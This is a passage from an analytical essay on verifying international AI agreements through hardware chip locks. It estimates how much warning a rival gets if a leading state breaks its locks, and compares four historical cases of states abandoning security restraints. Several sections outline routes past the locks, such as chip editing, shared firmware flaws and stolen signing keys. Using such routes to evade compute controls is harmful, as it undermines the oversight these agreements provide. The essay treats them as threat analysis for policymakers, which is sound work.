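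The rival could first ask for more evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a series of steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the suspect machines. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. A leader with something to hide would then have to respond to each request by either admitting it or openly breaching the agreement. This is probably the most realistic way for a lock to work as a tripwire against secret cheating.

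An honest leader might also refuse an inspection, because the data centre served its intelligence agencies. A leader that planned to cheat could give the same reason, and would have an incentive to cheat at its most sensitive sites, where that reason would be most believable. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand how inspectors would examine locks at secret sites. Inspectors might check seals and serial numbers without seeing any computation, but these checks would not detect a bypass that left the seals intact.

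Somebody also has to rule on disputed evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution in about 47 per cent of cases. The researchers argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. If Washington and Beijing followed precedent and inspected each other, a dispute over a broken seal would be one government's word against the other's.

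A neutral body would still need a reason to investigate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. They want anomalies in the monitoring data to trigger inspections automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. A leading AI state would itself be a great power, perhaps the strongest, so other governments would have even more reason to stay quiet. An automatic trigger would get inspectors to the data centre, but those governments would still have to decide whether to accept what the inspectors found.

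## How long a breach would take and how much warning it leaves

Even if inspectors find an altered chip and governments accept the finding, the rival may be too late to do anything about it. Usable warning is the time between the rival's decision to respond and the point at which a response would come too late. Counting in days from the first breach:

usable warning = day of no return − days to detect − days to confirm − days to decide

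If the result is zero or less, the rival learns what has happened but cannot change it. Daley likewise writes that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it. According to Gan, a 1989 US government assessment of verification for START, a treaty on strategic nuclear arms, similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

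The response takes time too. Ten days of usable warning are no help to a rival whose only response takes a month to prepare.

The day of no return is the hardest of these quantities to determine. It could be the day the leader copies a finished model to places its rival cannot reach, or the day it could survive any retaliation. In one version of Gan's scenario, the trailing state breaks a 36-month pause on the first day, and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The trailing state overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader then restarts and is still the first to reach the highest level of AI in Gan's model, in month 39.6. Being overtaken was irreversible only if the trailing state could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

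### Routes past the lock

If technicians have to alter chips one by one, their speed depends on the design of the lock. In Petrie's design, which spreads thousands of security blocks across each chip, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie notes that the most advanced chips have features smaller than the most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. Suppose the leader had a better tool that made one edit a minute, and each chip needed a thousand edits. One machine would take about 17 hours per chip, and the leader would need about 3,500 machines running day and night to unlock 5,000 chips a day.

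Other designs would take the technicians less work to breach. Ansari compares Petrie's blocks with a single guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure on each device. The cheapest option, which an early agreement might well have to use, would adapt the performance counters already on AI chips. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because software can reach those counters through the chip's firmware.

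If all the chips share a flaw, the time needed to unlock them no longer depends on how many there are. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out such a flaw in the software or firmware, and Petrie lists other possibilities. The leader might rewrite its programs to use only circuits that no security block controls, and these programs would run on every chip of that design. It might also steal the rival's signing key and issue its own licences. The chips would accept these as genuine, and inspectors would find nothing altered.

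Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who obtained one key could unlock only one batch. Putting several types of security block on each chip would similarly prevent a single flaw from unlocking the whole chip. Petrie would also require several independent parties to cooperate in signing. In a pledge between two states, that would mean dividing the rival's signing power among its own agencies or friendly governments.

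The leader may spend years looking for a shared flaw, but the rival gets no warning during that time if it sees nothing until the leader uses the flaw. AI systems that are good at finding software flaws could shorten the search, although designers could use the same systems to find and fix the flaws first.

The leader could also leave the old chips locked and install new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, and limits in the supply chain give their view some support. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, notes that ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. A leader could not equip a new chip factory quickly without other countries noticing.

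A leader that already controlled enough factories could replace its locked chips faster. If its computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, and all of that growth came from unlocked chips from the first day of a breach, those chips would have 46 per cent of the old fleet's computing power by day 100. In practice the switch would be slower, because Petrie's design wires the rival's public key into the chip, so the factory would need a modified design to leave the lock out. Still, replacement is gradual only if the agreement limits the growth of computing power or foreign suppliers can stop deliveries.

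Some preparation for a breach would be legal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse on a fixed date can use the remaining time to prepare for faster work afterwards. A leader planning a breach could likewise stockpile equipment and design experiments, which would bring the day of no return closer without anything the rival could call a violation.

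### How long the last licences run

A leader that has not bypassed any locks can keep its chips running until their last licences expire. Under a plain operating licence, it could spend that time on forbidden work. It could use the full fleet for 30 days on fresh 30-day licences, or for seven days on fresh seven-day ones.

The rival could halve these amounts by staggering renewals. If an equal share of the chips came up for renewal each day, the average chip would have half its licence left when the rival stopped signing. The leader would then get the equivalent of 15 days of full output from 30-day licences and three and a half days from seven-day ones. Both calculations assume that the rival stops signing as soon as the forbidden work begins. Each day the rival takes to notice the breach and decide to stop signing gives the leader another day of full output.

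If the chips also enforce a ruleset, the leader can use the remaining time only for permitted work, so a longer period is less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last one month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and that later ones could last longer. They would shorten the period again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

Some designs limit how short a licence can be. One of Petrie's alternative security blocks uses no cryptography, in case someone finds a way to break the usual methods. The block and the authoriser share a secret of 10,000 bits, and each licence must include 50 of them. Petrie proposes monthly licences for these blocks, because about 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. Daily licences could reveal all of it in 200 days. The main design has no such secret to use up and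 could work with daily licences.

Short licences also give the rival, which holds the keys, more power to interrupt the leader's economy. If the rival stops signing 90-day licences, some chips will keep running for nearly three months, which gives the two governments time to negotiate. With one-day licences, all the chips will stop within a day. The rival could threaten this in a trade dispute, and a failed connection or a mistake at the signing office could also stop the chips. That risk would give even an honest leader another reason to prepare a bypass.

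Aarne and Petrie describe a possible compromise that separates the chips used for AI research from those that run finished systems. A foreign veto would apply to the research chips. The others would have a ruleset that let them run approved systems but not carry out research. The rival could then issue short licences for research chips without being able to shut down a hospital's software. But the ruleset would have to reliably distinguish research from ordinary use, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be very difficult in early versions.

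Treaties usually provide warning by requiring notice of withdrawal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require 12 months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does. During that year, the departing state would have to help the others ensure that it could not develop dangerous AI after it left. The draft agreement's commentary suggests hardware locks as one way to enforce this, because the remaining parties could stop approving licences for that state's chips. If the leading state broke its locks without giving notice, its rival would have only as much time to respond as the engineering work of breaking them took.

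### A worked timeline

As an illustration, suppose a leader has a million locked chips, frees 5,000 of them a day, and immediately uses each one for forbidden work. It will have freed 10 per cent of the fleet by day 20 and half by day 100. By day 100, the freed chips will have done as much work as the full fleet would do in 25 days. If that is enough to complete the system the leader wants, day 100 is the point of no return.

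The rival needs 7 days to detect the breach, 14 to confirm it and 21 to decide what to do, so it decides on day 42, with 58 days of usable warning left. Detection within a week is plausible if inspectors are already on site and can recognise an altered chip. The leader would have altered 35,000 chips by the end of that week, so a random check of 100 chips would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip.

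Now suppose the leader has found a flaw that lets it unlock the whole fleet in a day. It completes the same 25 days of work on about day 26, while the rival is still confirming the breach or discussing its response, so the rival gets no usable warning.

The table shows the results for other speeds, with the same 42 days for the rival to detect, confirm and decide.

| Chips freed per day | Day of no return | Usable warning |
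|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 224 | 182 days |
| 5,000 | 100 | 58 days |
| 20,000 | 50 | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 30 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | none |

The warning disappears once the leader can free about 29,000 chips a day, a rate that would free the whole fleet in 34 days. But if the rival had settled its response in advance and needed only 14 days in total, it would have about 11 days left even if a breach freed the whole fleet at once. Governments can shorten their response time without any advance in hardware.

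If the leader breaks the locks openly, the rival doesn't need time to detect and confirm the breach. It would have 79 days of usable warning if the leader unlocked 5,000 chips a day. But the leader also wouldn't have to hide the work, which might let it unlock chips faster. At 10,000 a day, it would reach the point of no return on day 71, leaving the rival 50 days of usable warning, less than it had when the leader acted in secret.

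The result is also sensitive to how much computing the leader needs. If better methods halved that amount and the lock stayed the same, the day of no return would move from day 100 to day 71, and the usable warning would fall from 58 days to 29.

The timeline counts every chip equally, which makes more sense if the decisive step is one large training run than if it is a long series of experiments. Gan assumes that a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to double the pace of its research. A tenth of the fleet would then allow research at nearly a third of the full pace. By day 66, the leader would have made 25 days' worth of full-speed progress, and the rival would have 24 days left.

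An agreement that lasts for years also needs shorter deadlines for detecting a breach as it ages, because growing computing power speeds up a breach. A year into Gan's pause, the trailing state could catch up with the leader in 8.6 months. If the agreement gave inspectors a year to find a breach, they could meet that deadline by finding this one after ten months, when the trailing state could already have caught up.

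Monitoring can deter a breach without giving reliable warning of one. In Gan's main example, the trailing state has no reason to cheat once it faces a 32 per cent chance of discovery before it catches up. If it cheated anyway, because its government had misjudged the odds or valued winning more than Gan assumes, it would catch up undiscovered 68 per cent of the time. A rival that fears for its survival would want a higher chance of warning.

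### What 58 days is worth

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon. The research organisation METR defines it as the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are slower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months.

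In 58 days, the horizon grows by about 39 per cent if it doubles every four months, or by about 57 per cent if it doubles every 89 days. A system that could handle 16-hour tasks when the rival made its decision could handle tasks of 22 to 25 hours by the point of no return. But METR (May 2026) considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can be sure that the trend still holds for the best systems.

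Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (September 2026), a more recent measure, combines many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points in 58 days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 17 points higher than its GPT-5, released in August 2025. At the recent pace, the leader's AI would improve noticeably in 58 days, but by far less than it would with a new generation.

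These trends may not apply to a breach, because they come from companies that had all their chips, served paying customers and tested their systems before release. A leader breaking its locks would begin with a small part of its fleet, which would slow it down, but it could also stop serving customers and use that computing for research. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half of its computing for capabilities research and 5 per cent for safety research. Moving the other 45 per cent from customers to capabilities research would make that research about 38 per cent faster, on the same assumption about returns to computing.

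AI systems that help to build their successors could also make progress accelerate. In Gan's scenario, capability rises at a rate of

φ(F) × √(xK)

where F is the present level of capability, K is total computing power and x is the share used for capability research. The factor φ(F) measures how productive that research is, and it increases tenfold between a system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The whole journey takes 18 months at full speed. Under this equation, the first 58 days cover about 3 per cent of the distance and the last 58 days cover about 39 per cent.

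The same warning could therefore be ample early in such a period and dangerously short near its end. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a rival should not assume that progress during a two-month warning will always match the 2026 rate.

### Whether a decisive act could take hours

Aarne and Petrie doubted in April 2025 that a defector could gain a decisive advantage in the few hours that near-real-time monitoring might leave it. That figure depends on the rival responding almost immediately as well as detecting the breach immediately. In the worked timeline, a rival that detected the breach at once would still spend 35 days confirming it and deciding what to do, which would give the leader that long to finish. The leader would be limited to a few hours only if the rival had decided in advance how to respond and trusted the reports enough to act without further checks.

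The progress measures from 2026 support Aarne and Petrie on the development of new AI systems. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 0.3 per cent in 12 hours. Even at the fastest point in Gan's accelerating scenario, 12 hours of work covers less than 1 per cent of the distance. Five weeks is more worrying, because the last five weeks of that scenario cover about 28 per cent of the distance. That might be enough to matter if the leader was already close to a decisive system when it broke the locks.

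But these measures track what AI systems can do, and are little help in estimating how quickly a government could turn new abilities into military power. If that took months of building weapons and training forces, the rival would have more time than the measures suggest.

Aarne and Petrie's reassurance applies mainly to locks on capability. It is weaker for locks on use, because the leader could plan an attack for years and still comply until the day it launched. A cyberattack on an opponent's command systems might then take hours, and near-real-time reports would reach the rival while the attack was under way.

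### Why AI has no agreed breakout time

Nuclear inspectors typically judge how much usable warning they would have by a state's breakout time. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that this is how long the state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Experts can estimate it from the state's uranium stockpile and enrichment facilities, so inspectors can visit often enough to discover a breach before the state has finished.

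Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that nobody can yet estimate how long a state would need to gain a decisive advantage through AI, because there is no mature science of predicting how AI improves. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and researchers do not fully understand how the amount of computing used in training affects performance. A nuclear bomb needs a roughly known quantity of material, but no one knows how much computing would give a state a decisive advantage, or whether any amount would.

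Outsiders may also misjudge a state's starting point, because its government may have secretly discovered more efficient training methods that let it do more with the same chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the effect of such secrets on breakout times as an open research question. It adds that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a state with limited computing power. An agreement might then have to require states to delete their most capable systems, which appears difficult to verify.

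A better AI system can also help to build the next one, as *AI Breakout Time* points out, whereas enriched uranium does not help a state to enrich more. A limit set at 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous system could therefore leave much less than a fifth of the original time. The essay suggests that negotiators could choose a breakout time and adjust the permitted systems and chips to match it. For example, they might be able to permit twice as many chips for the same breakout time if the permitted system were weaker.

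The essay proposes an estimated breakout time of two to three years, modelled loosely on the nuclear agreement with Iran. The estimate would be so uncertain that the true figure might be only one year, which the author considers the minimum for slow-moving institutions to react. The 100 days in the worked timeline are little more than a quarter of that. The author also believes that fully automated AI research is only one or two years away, so reaching the target would mean destroying some of the best existing systems. These are one person's judgements, and the essay gives no method for calculating the figures.

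Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that an agreement should block violations in advance, because a penalty afterwards may come too late. A breakable lock can only delay a violation, but the delay is easier to estimate than the AI research that would follow. Engineers can measure how long it takes to alter one chip and count the machines that can do it. Aarne and Petrie propose giving randomly selected devices to outside security researchers and asking intelligence agencies to attack the production process under controlled conditions. Such tests could show the parties that a lock can be broken faster than its designers claimed, but they could not rule out a still faster method that the leader had found and kept secret.

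## What happened when states openly broke restraints

A rival that gets months of warning may still do nothing. States have openly abandoned security restraints before, and four cases show how other governments reacted: Germany in the Rhineland in 1936, the United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2001, North Korea in 2002 and Iran from 2021. None involved computer chips, but everyone could see the act and knew which government was responsible, so the cases test the part of the tripwire argument that concerns what happens after detection.

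### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine, or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. This gave France early warning of an attack and an undefended route into Germany's industrial heartland. Chadefaux counts a demilitarised zone among the sources of strength that a rising state can give up. Germany was a rising state in the 1930s, and it took back this source of strength by remilitarising the Rhineland.

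The agreed consequences looked severe. Article 44 of the Versailles treaty classed any violation as a hostile act. The Locarno treaty of 1925 required Britain and Italy to help France at once if Germany flagrantly breached the demilitarized zone, but only after each guarantor had satisfied itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. According to RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026), Britain, France and Italy also agreed in April 1935 to meet any such move with a "resolute reaction".

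German troops met no garrison when they marched into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, because France had withdrawn its troops by 1930. By the usual account, the Germans had orders to retreat if the French opposed them. France proposed joint action on 11 March, Britain refused, and France decided not to act alone. The League of Nations condemned Germany on 19 March, but only the Soviet Union supported sanctions.

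Germany benefited from the breach immediately. Parker (2011) notes in *The First Capitulation* that Germany could now assemble an attack in the west about a hundred miles further forward, and could also defend a more forward line. The benefit grew as Germany fortified its border, because France could no longer easily threaten Germany from the west if Germany attacked France's allies in the east.

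France's generals overestimated the German force and had no plan to expel it without mobilising, which ministers did not want to do a few weeks before an election. Italy had fallen out with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia. British ministers had already been exploring a deal that would let Germany remilitarise the Rhineland in return for limits on air attack. History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* adds that no section of British opinion was likely to sympathise with France. Many people in Britain felt that the Germans were only walking into their own back garden, a remark usually credited to Lord Lothian. A leading AI state that unlocked chips in its own data centres could describe the breach in much the same way.

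In the older view, given in a U.S. Naval Institute article (1955), Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 was perhaps the last important chance to check Hitler with relatively little effort. Governments at the time did not know what would follow. If Britain and France had reacted forcefully, later historians might have criticised them for overreacting, according to RealClearHistory. A government that responded to a broken chip lock would face the same difficulty, because if it succeeded, nobody would see the danger it had averted.

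### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001 to 2002

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against long-range missiles in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Each remained exposed to the other's retaliation, which reduced the temptation to strike first. Article XV allowed either side to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

President Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush 2001), he argued that the treaty kept the government from developing defences against future attacks by terrorists and others. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, about two and a half years after the announcement. The withdrawal was lawful, but it belongs here because the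 strongest state in the world openly dropped a restraint that its main nuclear rival wanted to keep.

For two years, Russian officials had tried to prevent the US withdrawal by warning that it would rock the foundations of global security (Mereu, 2001). They had also warned that more than 30 other security and disarmament agreements could collapse, according to the Arms Control Association. When the United States gave notice, Putin called the decision a mistake but said "with full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia's security (Putin, 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*). He said Russia had long had a system that could penetrate missile defences. The White House welcomed his statement the same day.

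Putin complained that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that Washington would only discuss how the two countries could leave it together. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, admitted that they had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis for joint withdrawal. Even so, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*, Putin told Russian viewers that the two countries should use their good relations to work out a new strategic framework soon.

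In May 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia gave up little by doing so, since START II had never entered into force. The wider collapse that Russian officials had predicted did not follow at the time.

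Russia's larger response came in March 2018, more than 16 years after Bush's announcement, when Putin presented new weapons that he described as an answer to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed it. They included a heavy intercontinental missile (Sarmat), a manoeuvring glide vehicle that carries a warhead (Avangard), a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Russia put Avangard into service at the end of 2019. The American withdrawal only partly explains these weapons, because Avangard grew out of Soviet work from the 1980s and Russia had other reasons to replace ageing missiles.

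These weapons were meant to preserve Russia's ability to retaliate. They did not stop the United States from building its defences. Russia could take 16 years to respond because its existing missiles would still have got through those defences in the meantime. A rival that expected an AI leader to neutralise its deterrent within months could not wait that long, and would have more reason than Putin had to treat the leader's exit as an emergency.

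### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put seals and cameras on the frozen facilities. Of the four restraints, this freeze most resembled a tamper-evident lock.

The deal broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil deliveries stopped. In December, North Korea announced that it would restart the facilities. According to an IAEA (2002) report to its board, North Korea also demanded that the agency remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, urged North Korea not to.

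On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor. It then removed the seals on a pond holding some 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. By 24 December it had cut most of the seals at the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing facility. In a later IAEA account, inspectors recalled watching the North Koreans cover the cameras and turn them to the wall while about a hundred officials and staff looked on. The inspectors recovered the recordings from all 15 cameras before they left the country on 31 December.

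North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The IAEA board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions. China, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States began joint talks with North Korea that August. On 9 October 2006, 1,388 days after it cut the first seals, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

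North Korea was far weaker than the United States, but its artillery could have killed many people in Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The US government was also preparing to invade Iraq. ElBaradei called the expulsion of his inspectors "a dangerous precedent", but he could not reverse it.

While the fuel rods were in the pond, other governments knew where the plutonium was and could in principle have destroyed it. American visitors found the pond empty in January 2004, so that opportunity had lasted little more than a year of those 1,388 days. Pressure or a new agreement could still have worked after that.

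### Iran from 2021

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited uranium enrichment and allowed close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. Its negotiators thought in terms of breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. In 2013 that was two to three months. The agreement raised it to at least a year for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Turning the uranium into a bomb takes longer. In 2013 an American official, Wendy Sherman, told senators that Iran would need up to a year to produce a weapon.

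The United States broke with the nuclear agreement first, when President Trump announced its withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified that Iran kept observing the limits for another year. Iran then abandoned them step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, along with the arrangements that had given inspectors wider access. In June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA concludes in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it will never be able to restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran made.

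Iran's breakout time fell to as little as one week by March 2022, according to an American estimate, and to "probably less than one week" by May 2025. State Department officials thought returning to the agreement would lengthen it again, but not to a full year, because Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. Similarly, if a leading AI state's engineers worked out how to defeat a chip lock, they would keep that knowledge even if the state later resealed every chip.

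Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants after the cameras had gone, and were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Other governments therefore had more than four years of warning, and they spent much of that time negotiating. They had good information about the uranium but poor information about the centrifuges.

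On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The finding may not have caused Israel's attack. Israel had spent much of 2024 weakening Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, which left Iran less able to hit back. That may explain the timing better than any new evidence about enrichment.

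### Sanctions that no ally could veto

The 2015 agreement also contained the automatic penalty that Patell and Guest treat as a partial precedent. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, the earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant reported a serious violation unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China, which could normally protect Iran with a veto, could not use one to stop the sanctions from returning.

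Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the UN sanctions on Iran returned a month later. The ordinary route took longer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA investigated Iran for more than three years before reporting it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council then passed six resolutions. The IAEA's board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the referral.

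Still, the penalty was automatic only after some government had decided to start the process, whereas chip licences lapse unless the rival acts. The three European states started it four and a half years after Iran had stopped observing the limits, and seven weeks before their right to do so expired. The United States had tried in August 2020, but most members of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the agreement.

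Restoring sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance. Russia and China weakened the sanctions by disputing their legal force. Shortly before the sanctions returned, Iran had agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. It declared that agreement void on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA board passed another resolution against Iran.

### Iran in 2026

The agency now had to rely on satellite images, which in February 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that the complex had been illegally attacked. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes this exchange and reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended talks between Iran and the United States on 17 and 26 February.

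Two days after the second of these meetings, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. They damaged some nuclear sites, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* finds no confirmed evidence of major damage to the country's nuclear facilities as a whole. The heaviest fighting ended in April, and in June the two sides signed a preliminary deal, as Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported. By November, further talks looked unlikely.

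Inspectors have returned to the Bushehr power station but not to the bombed sites. On 15 November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But the agency cannot verify where the 440.9 kilograms are or how much has survived. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

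The attackers appear to have halted enrichment at Iran's known plants but lost track of the nuclear material. Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that the US government now offers 20 million dollars for information about the nuclear programme. A state that attacked a rival's data centres could similarly reduce the threat from those sites without knowing what the rival was running elsewhere.

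### Warning, power and will

| | Restraint | Visible act | Time until it paid off | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | Demilitarised zone | Troops entered on 7 March 1936 | Same day, and more as Germany fortified the border | Condemnation, no force |
| ABM Treaty | Ban on nationwide missile defences | Notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001 | About two and a half years, to the first interceptors | Mild protest; exit from START II in 2002; new weapons presented in 2018 |
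| North Korea | Frozen plutonium facilities, with seals and cameras | Seals cut from 21 December 2002 | Fuel rods gone within about a year; nuclear test after almost four | Talks; broad UN sanctions after the test |
| Iran | Limits on enrichment, with close monitoring | Monitoring cut on 23 February 2021; cameras removed in June 2022 | Breakout time of about a week by March 2022; no known weapon | Talks; strikes in June 2025; UN sanctions in September 2025; war in 2026 |

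Lack of information did not explain any of the other governments' failures to act in these cases. Except in the Rhineland, they also had a year or more before the state that broke the restraint gained the full benefit. Longer warning did not reliably produce a stronger response, and often only allowed more time for talks.

Relative power mattered mainly because it affected how badly the violator could hurt whoever responded. The United States could have defeated either North Korea or Iran. It did not attack North Korea, which had Seoul within artillery range, but it attacked Iran after Israel had weakened Iran's defences and its main ally. An AI leader would probably become harder to hurt, and more able to hurt others, the longer a breach went on, so a rival that waited for a favourable moment, as Israel did, might never get one.

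The Rhineland shows that power achieves little without the will to use it. France had a large army next door and two treaties on its side, but its leaders did not want to risk a war over German soldiers in Germany. Russia had reason to do little in 2001 because it did not feel endangered.

Agreeing on consequences beforehand helped when it left little to decide later. The Locarno guarantors had promised immediate help but kept the right to judge whether the breach was serious enough, and they used that right to do nothing. Resolution 2231 specified the penalty and the deadline and removed the usual veto. The penalty took effect, but it did not make Iran comply. Even a penalty that is certain to be imposed can be too small, which is also what critics say about lapsed licences.

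Violators also moved in steps, which made it harder for other states to respond. Iran took almost two years to abandon the limits of the 2015 agreement, and no single step looked like a reason for war. A leading AI state might similarly begin by refusing one inspection, or by unlocking one site for what it called urgent maintenance.

Everyone knew which state had acted, but that did not settle who was to blame. Germany pointed to France's new pact with the Soviet Union, North Korea to the end of the oil deliveries, and Iran to the American withdrawal. Iran had the best case, since inspectors had confirmed its compliance for a year after the United States left. A leading AI state that broke its locks would presumably accuse its rival of cheating first, and other governments that wanted to stay out of the dispute could treat the accusation as a reason to do so.

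### What four cases cannot settle

Four cases are few, and different ones could point the other way. In May 1967, for example, Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel, which had declared ten years earlier that it would regard a closure as grounds for war, attacked Egypt two weeks later.

Breaches that never happened are also missing from the comparison. Suppose 20 governments considered breaking a restraint, and 16 decided against it because they expected a harsh response. Anyone who studied only the four that expected to get away with it would conclude that visible restraints hardly ever work. Violators can also choose when to act. Hitler acted after Italy had fallen out with Britain and France, and North Korea cut the seals while the US government was preoccupied with Iraq. Both met weak responses, but a breach at another time might have met a stronger one. Iran's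 compliance until 2019 suggests that an agreement can restrain a state for some years, though the hope of trade and investment may have mattered as much as the fear of sanctions.

These cases differ from the chip lock mainly in who broke the restraint. North Korea and Iran were far weaker than the states that opposed them, and Germany in 1936 had not yet overtaken its neighbours. The ABM case is the only one in which the strongest state left, and it withdrew lawfully from a restraint that its rival could manage without. None of the four cases shows a dominant state breaking a restraint that its rival needed to survive.

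North Korea cut the seals in front of inspectors and was not attacked, so one could argue that a much stronger AI leader would find it even easier to break the locks with impunity. But a state that expects to lose its independence has more reason to risk a forceful response than Britain had in 1936.

The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 is perhaps the closest parallel to a dominant state leaving an agreement, although that agreement mostly restrained Iran. Iran was too weak to punish the United States directly. After a year, it resumed the enrichment that the agreement had limited, which gave it something to bargain with and eventually led to attacks on it.

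## What rivals could do with the warning

A rival that has seen the leader break its chip locks could stop signing licences, speed up its own AI programme, cut the leader off from chipmaking supplies, gather allies, sabotage data centres or threaten war. Most peaceful responses would be too slow to stop a project already under way, or would hurt the leader without affecting the project. Violence might stop it, but would risk war with a state that may already be stronger.

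In the worked timeline, the leader each day unlocks 5,000 of its million chips, the rival decides to respond on day 42, and the point of no return comes on day 100. This leaves 58 days for any response to take effect.

### Refusing to sign licences

The rival can stop signing the same day. If the leader has just renewed seven-day licences for all its locked chips, those chips stop on day 49. About 755,000 chips are then idle, and by day 100 the leader has lost the equivalent of 32 days of work by its whole fleet.

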